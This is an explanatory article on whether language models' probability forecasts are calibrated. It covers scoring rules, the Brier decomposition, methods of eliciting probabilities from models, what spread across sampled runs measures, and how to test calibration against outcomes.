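# Are language models' probability forecasts calibrated, and what does disagreement among sampled agents measure?

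## What it means for a forecast to be calibrated

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A forecaster is *calibrated* when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Weather services have issued and scored probability forecasts for decades, and researchers have more recently begun to obtain them from large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots.

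Suppose someone asks a model, ten separate times, how likely it is that US consumer prices will rise by at least 4% in the year to next March, and it answers 22, 25, 28, 28, 30, 30, 33, 35, 38 and 41%. The average is 31%, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the answers typically lie from the average, is about 6 percentage points. To decide whether to trust the average, we need to know whether events to which this model gives about 31% happen about 31% of the time. We also need to know what the spread means. It may reflect how little information the model has about inflation, or it may be a by-product of the random way in which models produce text.

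Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system in which several copies of a model search the news and forecast independently. They found single runs (one run is one sampled answer to a question) unstable, which they attribute to missed information, attachment to a wrong starting frequency, and randomness in the model's output. Averaging ten runs improved their Brier score, an error measure defined below on which lower is better, from 0.1182 to 0.1140. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) got a larger improvement, from 0.152 to 0.142, by averaging ten runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with news search. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) measured how much runs differ, using five runs of a GPT-5.4 system on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The average standard deviation was 0.041, or about 4 percentage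 points. Averaging helps, but it doesn't remove a mistake that all the runs share, so the averaged forecast may still be untrustworthy.

### Where the numbers come from

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

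A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one evens out the chances. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1 have about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and 55% and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so ten runs ought to be identical, but *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM Settings* (2024) documents outputs that still vary. Changing the temperature therefore changes how much ten runs differ without changing the model's knowledge. If the system searches the web, the runs can also grow further apart, because one different word early on may lead to a different query and different articles.

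When a model answers "30%", the number it writes is its *stated probability*. This differs from the probability the model gave to the token "30", which could have been 90% or 5%. A researcher can also ask for a plain "Yes" or "No" and compute a *token-derived probability* from the probabilities the model gives to those two tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model's stated probabilities may be well calibrated while its token-derived probabilities are not, or the reverse.

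Calibration also depends on how the model was trained. A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Training penalises it according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so it does best by matching the true frequencies. The chatbots and agents that people ask for forecasts have also had *post-training* on examples, human preferences or rewards, which makes them follow instructions but no longer pushes their token probabilities towards those frequencies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training tends to make calibration worse even where it raises accuracy.

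### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast of 70% can hardly be wrong, since the event was allowed to go either way. Evaluation needs many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The most common rule comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the difference between forecast and outcome. In its modern form, for $N$ yes/no questions with forecasts $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the *Brier score* is

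$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The 1950 version added the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as today's.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the *log score*, the average of $\log p$ for events that happened and $\log(1-p)$ for events that did not. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The two scores differ mostly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, moving the forecast from 90% to 99% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. For a forecast of 100%, the log penalty is infinite.

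Both are *proper scoring rules*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to show it. A forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $r$ expects a score of

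$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $r=p$. With a belief of 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected 0.21 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. The square is essential. If the rule were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the honest 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 and the exaggerated 100% only 0.30, so the rule would reward false certainty. Under the squared rule, as Brier put it, a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

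Calibration has a measure of its own, the *expected calibration error* or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into groups of similar size, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k w_k\,|\bar p_k-q_k| .$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of all forecasts that fall in group $k$, $\bar p_k$ is the average forecast in that group, and $q_k$ is the fraction of the group's events that happened. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster can bring it close to zero without learning anything about the individual questions, by giving every question the *base rate*, the fraction of all events in the set that happen.

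That trick fails on *discrimination*, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly picked event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly picked event that did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. Since the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, halving every forecast leaves it unchanged but may ruin their calibration.

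*Sharpness* is how far the forecasts on different questions move away from the base rate. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Sharpness can therefore be judged before any of the events has happened. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

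### Two forecasters and a hundred questions

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 33 turn out "yes". Forecaster A gives each question a 33% chance of "yes". Forecaster B gives 30 of the questions a 90% chance, and 24 of those turn out "yes". B gives the other 70 a 10% chance, and 9 of those turn out "yes".

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.130 |
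| Log score (higher is better) | −0.634 | −0.435 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.05 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.82 |

A is perfectly calibrated. B is mildly *overconfident*, meaning its forecasts are too close to 0 and 1. Its 90% events happened 80% of the time and its 10% events happened 13% of the time. Forecasts that stay too close to the base rate are *underconfident*. B is still more useful than A for making decisions. Someone who can prepare for only 30 of the 100 events would have to pick at random using A's forecasts, and would prepare for about 10 of the 33 that happen. Using B's forecasts, they could pick the 30 events given a 90% chance, 24 of which happen.

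The Brier score puts B ahead because it measures calibration and discrimination together, and it is possible to separate the two. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how in 1973, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. In a group of questions that all have the forecast $p$, and of which a fraction $q$ happen, the average squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

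The first term on the right is the miscalibration of that group. The second is the error that would remain if the forecast were exactly $q$. Averaged over all groups, this second term equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is the base rate, minus the weighted squared distances of the group frequencies from the base rate. Hence

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} .$$

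The literature usually calls the middle term "reliability", a confusing name for something that should be small. For B the numbers are:

- uncertainty: 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221
- calibration loss: 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.80)² + 0.7 × (0.10 − 0.129)² = 0.004
- resolution: 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.33)² + 0.7 × (0.129 − 0.33)² = 0.095

and 0.221 + 0.004 − 0.095 gives back 0.130. For A the last two terms are both zero, so its whole score is the uncertainty term. B pays 0.004 for its overconfidence and gains 0.095 by sorting likely events from unlikely ones.

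There is another way to read the same terms, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, uses to simplify the proof. Replace B's 90% by the observed 80%, and its 10% by the observed 13%. The score improves from 0.130 to 0.126, and that improvement is the calibration loss. The distance from the corrected 0.126 to A's 0.221 is the resolution. So a forecaster with B's faults is cheap to repair, at least if the same faults persist on new questions. No such relabelling can help A, whose single number gives a correction nothing to work with. (The split is exact when all forecasts in a group are the same number. Grouping forecasts that merely lie close together leaves a small remainder.)

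Sharp forecasts made without knowledge of the events can score worse than always answering 50%. If someone assigned B's thirty 90% forecasts and seventy 10% forecasts to events at random, the set would be just as sharp, but about a third of the events in each group would happen. The expected Brier score would be about 0.36, much worse than A's score and worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A calibrated forecaster avoids this problem because the forecasts equal the observed frequencies, so moving further from the base rate is the same as gaining resolution. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) states more generally that, among calibrated forecasts, minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising sharpness.

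The uncertainty term depends only on the questions and equals the score that a constant base-rate forecast would get. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore counts a forecast as useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration loss. The uncertainty term is also one reason why Brier scores from different question sets cannot be used to rank forecasters. Alur and colleagues report 0.118 for a single run, and the later GPT-5.1 experiment reports 0.152, but these scores come from different questions, so the gap does not support any conclusion about the two systems.

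The language model with the best score may also not be the best calibrated. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different proper scoring rules as the reward, and tested them on 965 questions about news events. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648, with an ECE of 0.057. The copy trained on the log score had the lowest ECE, 0.043, with a Brier score of 0.1653. The difference in Brier score is too small to mean much, but choosing by ECE would still give a different model than choosing by Brier score. Always forecasting the base rate of 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

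### Chance and ignorance

Calibration concerns whether the average of the agents' forecasts can be trusted. Interpreting the scatter among those forecasts requires distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the right forecast for heads is 50%, and nothing anyone could learn would improve it. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin for dice. Suppose instead that the statistics office has already printed the inflation report, and a forecaster who hasn't read it gives a 50% chance that the figure is above 4%. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and reading the report would remove it.

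A forecaster might say 50% about a coin toss or about the contents of an unread report, and neither the number nor the outcome shows how much the forecaster knew. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) treats the chance of an event as itself uncertain. Two forecasters might both answer 60%, one nearly sure that the true chance is 60%, give or take 7 percentage points, and the other willing to accept almost anything from 40% to 80%. They receive the same log score whatever happens, because the score for a single yes/no event depends only on the stated probability and the outcome. Yes/no results on one-off events therefore give little direct information about how well founded a probability is, which is a large part of the appeal of looking at the spread across runs or agents. But the spread may not supply the missing information, since ten runs of a model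 that knows nothing about the unread report could all return 50%, just as they would for the coin.

Most questions about the future involve both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Next March's inflation depends partly on facts a diligent forecaster could find today, such as rents and energy contracts, and partly on shocks nobody can foresee. What counts as aleatoric depends on the knowledge available when the forecast is made.

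This mixture distinguishes forecasting from answering questions that already have a correct answer, the task used in most research on language models' confidence. A model asked when the Eiffel Tower opened may answer "1889" and add that it is 70% confident. The 70% is the model's probability that its own answer is correct, and the uncertainty is almost entirely epistemic. Dai and colleagues note that on mathematics problems, a perfect system would always be right and always be 100% confident. But a perfect forecaster of inflation, with all the knowledge available today, might still have to give a probability of 70%.

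Good calibration on factual questions is weak evidence of good calibration on forecasts, because a model can be good at recognising what it remembers and poor at judging how often governments fall. Repeated sampling also produces candidate answers to a factual question but probabilities for a forecast. If nine out of ten runs answer "1889" to a factual question, the share that agree can serve as a rough measure of confidence. If ten runs on the inflation question all return 50%, their agreement is no reason to move the forecast towards 0 or 100%.

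## Getting a probability out of a model

A language model computes probabilities for tokens rather than events. Someone who wants its probability that US consumer prices will rise by at least 4% can ask it to write the number, or ask for "Yes" or "No" and compare the weights it gives to the two words. They can also ask for a number and average over all the numbers the model might have written, or ask for "Yes" or "No" many times and count the answers. These methods can give widely different results for the same model and question because each estimates a different quantity.

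### A stated probability

Asking for the probability works with any model that accepts a prompt, including closed models that return only text. Dai and colleagues used a typical prompt. They told the model that it was an expert forecaster and gave it the question, the rules for deciding the outcome, today's date and the closing date. The model had to write a rationale and then a number between 0 and 1, using the base rate if it couldn't answer. Yuan and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that accuracy counted and overconfidence would lose points, and they asked for up to five reasons on each side.

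The model samples its stated probability, like the rest of its text, from a distribution that depends on the rationale it has just written. Another sample could give a different number, and nothing in this process ensures that the stated probabilities are calibrated.

### The weight on "Yes"

To get a token-derived probability, one asks for a one-word answer and reads the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the software draws one:

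$$\hat p=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}.$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 24% and "No" 72%, the forecast is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.72), or 25%. This calculation leaves out the 4% assigned to other tokens. The method requires a model with downloadable weights or a provider that returns token probabilities.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) requested the 100 most likely next tokens from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and added up the probabilities of those that read "yes" or "no", ignoring spaces and capitalization. The median total probability of the two answers was 96.8%, but on questions of the form "is it either A or B?", the total was below 80% in about three cases out of ten. The rescaled result looks equally precise in those cases, so it is worth recording the total before rescaling.

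This quantity is the probability that the model answers "Yes", given that it answers at all. It may differ from the probability of the event. For example, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and must answer yes or no will sensibly say "no" every time.

### The expected number

A stated probability discards the other numbers the model might have written. With access to token probabilities, one can recover them and take the average,

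$$\hat p=\sum_j w_j v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is a number and $w_j$ is the probability that the model writes it. Suppose that, after some rationale, a model has a 50% chance of writing "30", 20% of writing "25", 15% "35", 10% "20" and 5% "70". The single most likely answer is 30%, and the expected number is 30.75%.

Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, worked out the steps for a neighbouring task, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o predicts the correlation between two columns of data:

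1. Ask for the answer in a fixed format, so that the number is easy to locate in the output.
2. At each token of the number, read off the most likely tokens and their probabilities.
3. Combine these into every possible number, multiplying the token probabilities, and discard whatever is not a number in the allowed range.
4. Merge different spellings of the same number, such as "0.65" and ".65", and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

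The same steps would work for the probability of an event. The third step is approximate because the probabilities for the later tokens are conditional on the earlier tokens that the model actually wrote. The product is therefore exact only for numbers that share those earlier tokens.

The result estimates the average number the model would write after one particular rationale. It removes the randomness of sampling the final number, but another rationale could still lead to a different number. The standard deviation of the weights was far too small to serve as a measure of the model's uncertainty about the correlations. When Gong and Castro Fernandez smoothed the weights by a standard statistical rule, their 95% intervals contained the true correlation only 59.9% of the time. Coverage rose to 89.2% after they widened the distributions by an amount fitted to 300 other correlations.

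### The share of runs that answer "Yes"

Without access to token probabilities, one can still estimate a probability by asking the model for "Yes" or "No" repeatedly and counting the answers. Three "Yes" answers in ten runs give 30%. If the model's long-run share of "Yes" answers is 30%, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ runs is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/n}$, or about 14 percentage points with ten runs and 5 points with a hundred. The share depends on the temperature, and at temperature 0 it is usually either 0 or 100%.

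The share estimates how often the model concludes "Yes". If an event has a 70% chance and the model correctly rates it as more likely than not in all ten runs, every answer will be "Yes" and the share will be 100%. The method gives the right probability only if the model's conclusions happen to vary in proportion to the event's chances.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a related idea as a theoretical benchmark. Its "Monte Carlo forecaster" simulates the world many times and reports the fraction of simulations in which the event occurs. Each run draws an outcome, so a forecast of 70% means the event did not occur in 30% of the runs. A model that answers a yes/no question usually gives its best guess instead, so the fraction of yes answers across samples is not the fraction of simulations in which the event occurs.

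### What reasoning does to the token weights

Most forecasting prompts ask for reasoning first, and this changes what the weight on "Yes" measures. Write $r$ for a rationale the model might produce. Its overall probability of answering "Yes" is

$$P(\text{Yes})=\sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid r).$$

If the model writes one rationale $r$ before answering, the token weights give only $P(\text{Yes}\mid r)$ for that rationale. After a rationale arguing that inflation will stay below 4%, the model will almost always answer "No". The weight then measures whether the answer agrees with the rationale, and it will be close to 0 or 1 even if the model could easily have argued for the opposite answer.

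Suppose 30% of a model's rationales favour "Yes", each followed by a weight of 98% on "Yes", and the rest favour "No", each followed by a weight of 2% on "Yes". The overall probability of "Yes" is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 30.8%, but a single reading returns either 98% or 2%. If 30.8% is also the true chance of the event, and chance alone determines which rationale appears, single readings have an expected Brier score of 0.41, against 0.21 for the overall figure. Averaging over many rationales recovers the overall figure, and measuring the share of runs that answer "Yes" does this. A token weight read after one rationale therefore gives hardly more information than a single "Yes" or "No".

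Dai and colleagues compared stated and token-derived probabilities on real forecasting questions. They collected 11,355 yes/no questions from Polymarket and from Metaculus, a website where people submit probability forecasts, leaving out those with little activity. The test set had 1,614 questions (1,194 from Polymarket and 420 from Metaculus), all of which resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had no news search and wrote a rationale before answering in either format. The comparison was a by-product of the study's main purpose, which was to train a small model that corrects such forecasts.

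| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, token-derived | Brier, stated | Brier, token-derived | Token-derived forecasts on the wrong side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.265 | 0.157 | 0.265 | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.158 | 0.232 | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.185 | 0.222 | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.144 | 0.262 | 0.174 | 0.261 | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 | 0.216 | 0.169 | 0.217 | 23.2% |
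| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.124 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.166 | 17.3% |

The token-derived probabilities have the larger calibration error for all six models, and for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B it is more than twice as large. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the rationale, which they say pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. They did not run a version without a rationale, but their figures fit the explanation closely. If every forecast were exactly 0 or 1, each squared error would also be 0 or 1, so the Brier score would equal the share of wrong answers. The ECE would equal that share too. In the table, the token-derived Brier score, ECE and share of wrong answers are nearly equal for every model.

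Discrimination declined much less. For Llama-3.3-70B the AUC was 0.655 with stated probabilities and 0.656 with token-derived ones, and for Qwen3-32B it was 0.661 and 0.664. The AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.05 for the other four models. The token-derived probabilities ranked the questions about as well as the stated ones, at least for the first two models, but they were far too extreme.

Qwen2.5-7B is the exception, with a slightly better Brier score for its token-derived probabilities than for its stated ones. In this test set 83% of the questions resolved "No", so a program that always answered "No" with certainty would have a Brier score and an ECE of 0.17. Qwen2.5-7B came close to doing that, and its AUC of 0.568 shows that it did little to distinguish questions that resolved "Yes" from those that resolved "No". A constant forecast of 17% would have had a Brier score of 0.141, better than the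 stated probabilities of all six models. These models are fairly weak forecasters from 2024 and 2025, and the gap between the two methods may be different for stronger ones.

Token weights can be good forecasts when a model is trained to use them as probabilities. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B with a loss that included the Brier score of its weight on "Yes", so the weight became the forecast. The model read GPT-5.1's forecasts and arguments for a group of related questions, then answered without writing any reasoning. On questions published after the model's release, the fine-tuned token weights had a Brier score of 0.138, better than the 0.152 for GPT-5.1's stated probabilities. So token weights can still be useful when the prompt contains an argument. In this case, the arguments covered several questions and gave reasons on both sides, and the training penalized extreme weights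 that turned out wrong.

### Earlier findings on factual questions

It may surprise readers of the older literature that token weights did poorly. Dai and colleagues call their token-derived method P(True), after a procedure that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In that procedure, the model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true or false, and the weight on "True" serves as its confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked models trained on human feedback to state their confidence in words or numbers. Dai and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that such simple signals can be well calibrated, but they also cite *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which found that stated confidence tends to be too high.

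These results need not conflict with the forecasting comparison. In the older work, the model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. If a model can reliably answer a factual question, it should put a weight near 1 on "True", so reasoning that ends in near-certainty may be a success. But sound reasoning can't justify near-certainty about next year's inflation if the available evidence supports only 70%.

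In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) derived confidence from the token weights of thirteen small, older models on Metaculus questions. Their "Brier score" is the squared distance between the models' confidence and a confidence figure based on the human crowd's forecasts, so it measures how far the models differ from the crowd rather than whether their probabilities match what happened.

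### Faults that show before the outcome

Some defects are visible as soon as a model answers, such as overuse of a few numbers. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B for probabilities in a classification task, its 960 answers included only eight different values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. A forecaster using such a coarse scale cannot distinguish a 1-in-20 risk from a 1-in-100 risk, which matters a great deal for rare events.

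A model may also fall back on a default. Gong and Castro Fernandez asked GPT-4o for an expected correlation and a standard deviation expressing its uncertainty. In 74% of 2,096 cases the standard deviation was 0.1. When they replaced the column names with random strings, which removed all information about the data, it was 0.1 in 46 of 50 cases. Asked what sample size it was assuming, GPT-4o answered 100 every time. If the true correlation were zero, estimates from samples of 100 would vary by about 0.1 by chance. The number therefore described sampling error in an imaginary dataset, but the relevant uncertainty was about what the columns contained. Asking a model for a standard deviation is thus not an easy substitute for measuring the spread across runs.

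The wording of a prompt also affects the forecast. Paleka and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-mini pairs of forecasting questions that differed only in phrasing, and in more than half of the pairs the two forecasts disagreed by more than the allowed margin. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) added irrelevant remarks, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way," to requests for stock-market forecasts. Most of the remarks made the answers to related questions significantly less consistent with each other. An expression of optimism and an uninformed guess of 70% had the largest effects.

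That kind of misfit is called *incoherence*. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite must add up to 1, and winning by at least 5% cannot be more likely than winning by at least 1%. Forecasts that break such rules cannot all be right, whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues built ten checks of this kind. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a simple model of a market. For an event with forecast $a$ and its opposite with forecast $b$, the guaranteed profit is

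$$-2\log\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

This is zero when $a+b=1$. For forecasts of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers took as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points away from 100%, it is nearly 0.06, because an error counts for more near 0% or 100%. By this standard, o1-mini failed the test of opposites on 58% of the pairs built from market and forecasting-site questions and 52% of those built from news articles.

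Miscalibration can be detected without knowing any outcomes, by comparing a model's probabilities for events with its probabilities for their opposites. Exactly one event in each pair happens, so if both sets of probabilities are calibrated, their averages over many pairs add up to 1. Li and colleagues tested this with 480 pairs of statements, one saying that a label applied to a text and the other that it did not. Qwen3.8-27B's token-derived probabilities added up to 0.74 on average and its stated probabilities to 1.05, so the first were too low on average and the second too high. The sum for an individual pair differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 with token-derived probabilities and 0.122 with stated ones. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the token-derived probabilities favoured "No" for both the statement and its negation. These were classification questions and the model answered without reasoning,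 so the size of these errors may not carry over to forecasts.

Newer forecasting systems still give incoherent probabilities. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with news search on ForecastBench, a set of questions drawn from prediction markets and public data. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically missed a sum of 1 by about 22 percentage points (the squared gap averaged 0.047). Andrews and Sarkar compared fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on 14 related events concerning a stock's next daily return. Their measure is also a guaranteed betting profit. It equals the smallest adjustment that would make all 14 probabilities coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

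Sampling noise does not explain most of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Asking for all 14 probabilities in a single prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence, which suggests that the model can apply the rules of probability when it sees the events together. Noise played a larger part in the search-based system of Yuan and colleagues, where averaging ten runs reduced violations by 42% for sets of outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%.

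Incoherent forecasts are a useful warning sign, but coherence is a poor target, since a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the test of opposites. Among the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones tended to have better Brier scores (rank correlation 0.91), although some of them may have seen the outcomes in training. Paleka and colleagues found that the correlation depends on the check. On their two question sets, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for violations of the rule for opposites. When they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts passed those checks more often but did not reliably become more accurate.

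### What speaks for each method

Having the model state a probability is the natural default for most forecasting work. This method elicits the quantity of interest directly, works with closed models, and lets the model research and reason before answering. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, it was also better calibrated than the other method for every model. Its coarse scale is a drawback mainly for very likely and very unlikely events.

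The probability a model assigns to "Yes" requires only one token and can take any value between 0 and 1. It also varies smoothly with the model's parameters, which makes it convenient to train directly on outcomes. It therefore suits a model fine-tuned to forecast this way, but it is a bad choice for an ordinary chat model that has just produced an answer by reasoning step by step.

The expected number suits someone who has access to token probabilities and wants to keep the model's reasoning. It needs only one run, reduces the bias toward round numbers, and removes the noise from sampling the final number. But the evidence for it comes from correlations, so anyone using it for events should first check it against ordinary stated probabilities.

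Counting "Yes" answers takes the most runs of any method, and there is the least reason to think it measures an event's probability. But it works without token probabilities and with models that are bad at putting numbers on their judgements. If the model will state a probability, averaging the probabilities from ten runs takes no more runs than counting ten answers, and it preserves the difference between a hesitant "Yes" and a confident one.

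## Testing calibration against outcomes

A calibration test needs many forecasts, preferably several hundred. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's forecasts will probably have to run the test themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### The procedure

1. Choose all the questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and write down the deadline and the rule that will decide each one.
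2. Record each forecast with its date, the model version, the prompt and whatever the model retrieved. If the forecast to be used is an average of ten runs, test the average, because it can be calibrated differently from the single runs.
3. Wait for the outcomes and record them all, including the awkward ones.
4. Sort the forecasts into groups, either of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) or with equal numbers of forecasts.
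5. For each group, plot the observed frequency against the average forecast. This plot is a *reliability diagram*, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal.
6. Put an error bar on each point.
7. Report the ECE together with the Brier score and the AUC, and give the Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast for comparison.

A point below the diagonal means the events happened less often than forecast. An overconfident forecaster therefore has points below the diagonal on the right of the diagram and above it on the left.

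Wrongly recorded outcomes distort calibration results most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If 2% of outcomes are wrong, events with a true chance of 99% will appear to happen only 97% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates of 1–5% for one set of questions resolved by a search-based system. It also shows that, with such errors, forecasters can improve their log score by avoiding extreme probabilities. In the paper's model, where true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a calibrated forecaster facing 2% errors would score best by never going below about 4% or above 96%.

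### How much error chance produces

Suppose a forecaster gives 100 independent events an 80% chance, and 80% is right for each of them. The number that happen will still vary. The standard error of the observed frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points, so anything from 72 to 88 events is unremarkable. With 30 events the standard error is 7 points, and even 20 or 28 out of 30 would be weak evidence against the forecasts.

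These errors make the ECE too high for a well-calibrated forecaster. A group that comes out 5 points high does not offset one that comes out 5 points low, because the ECE ignores the direction of the gaps. The average size of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should therefore expect

$$\text{ECE}\approx\sum_k w_k\sqrt{\frac{2\,p_k(1-p_k)}{\pi\,n_k}},$$

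where $n_k$ is the number of forecasts in group $k$. Take 300 questions in ten groups of 30, with forecasts of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The standard errors run from 4 points in the outer groups to 9 in the middle and average 7.2. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an expected ECE of 0.058. About one perfect forecaster in twenty would show more than 0.08. A forecaster who was really 5 points off in every group would average about 0.07, so 300 questions can hardly distinguish the two.

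This floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so it is about 0.03 with 1,000 questions and 0.02 with 3,000. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives a floor of 0.20 for a set of 25 items. Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules on 965 questions and found ECEs as low as 0.043. Much of that lowest figure may be noise, because the floor for 965 questions can be as high as 0.03 with ten groups. Dai and colleagues measured ECEs of 0.11 to 0.27 on 1,614 questions, which are too large for chance to explain.

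Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. It also affected the choice among three methods of correcting a model's probabilities. Using the ordinary ECE, they chose the best method for only three of ten image classifiers, compared with seven using a less biased version. Estimates were more accurate when each group held the same number of forecasts than when each covered an equal range of probabilities.

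Using fewer groups lowers the floor but can hide real errors. Suppose one group contains fifty forecasts of 42%, of which 26 come true, and fifty of 58%, of which 24 come true. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 50%, so the group adds nothing to the ECE, even though both sets of forecasts were off by 10 points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, apart from sampling noise, grouping can only lower the calibration error.

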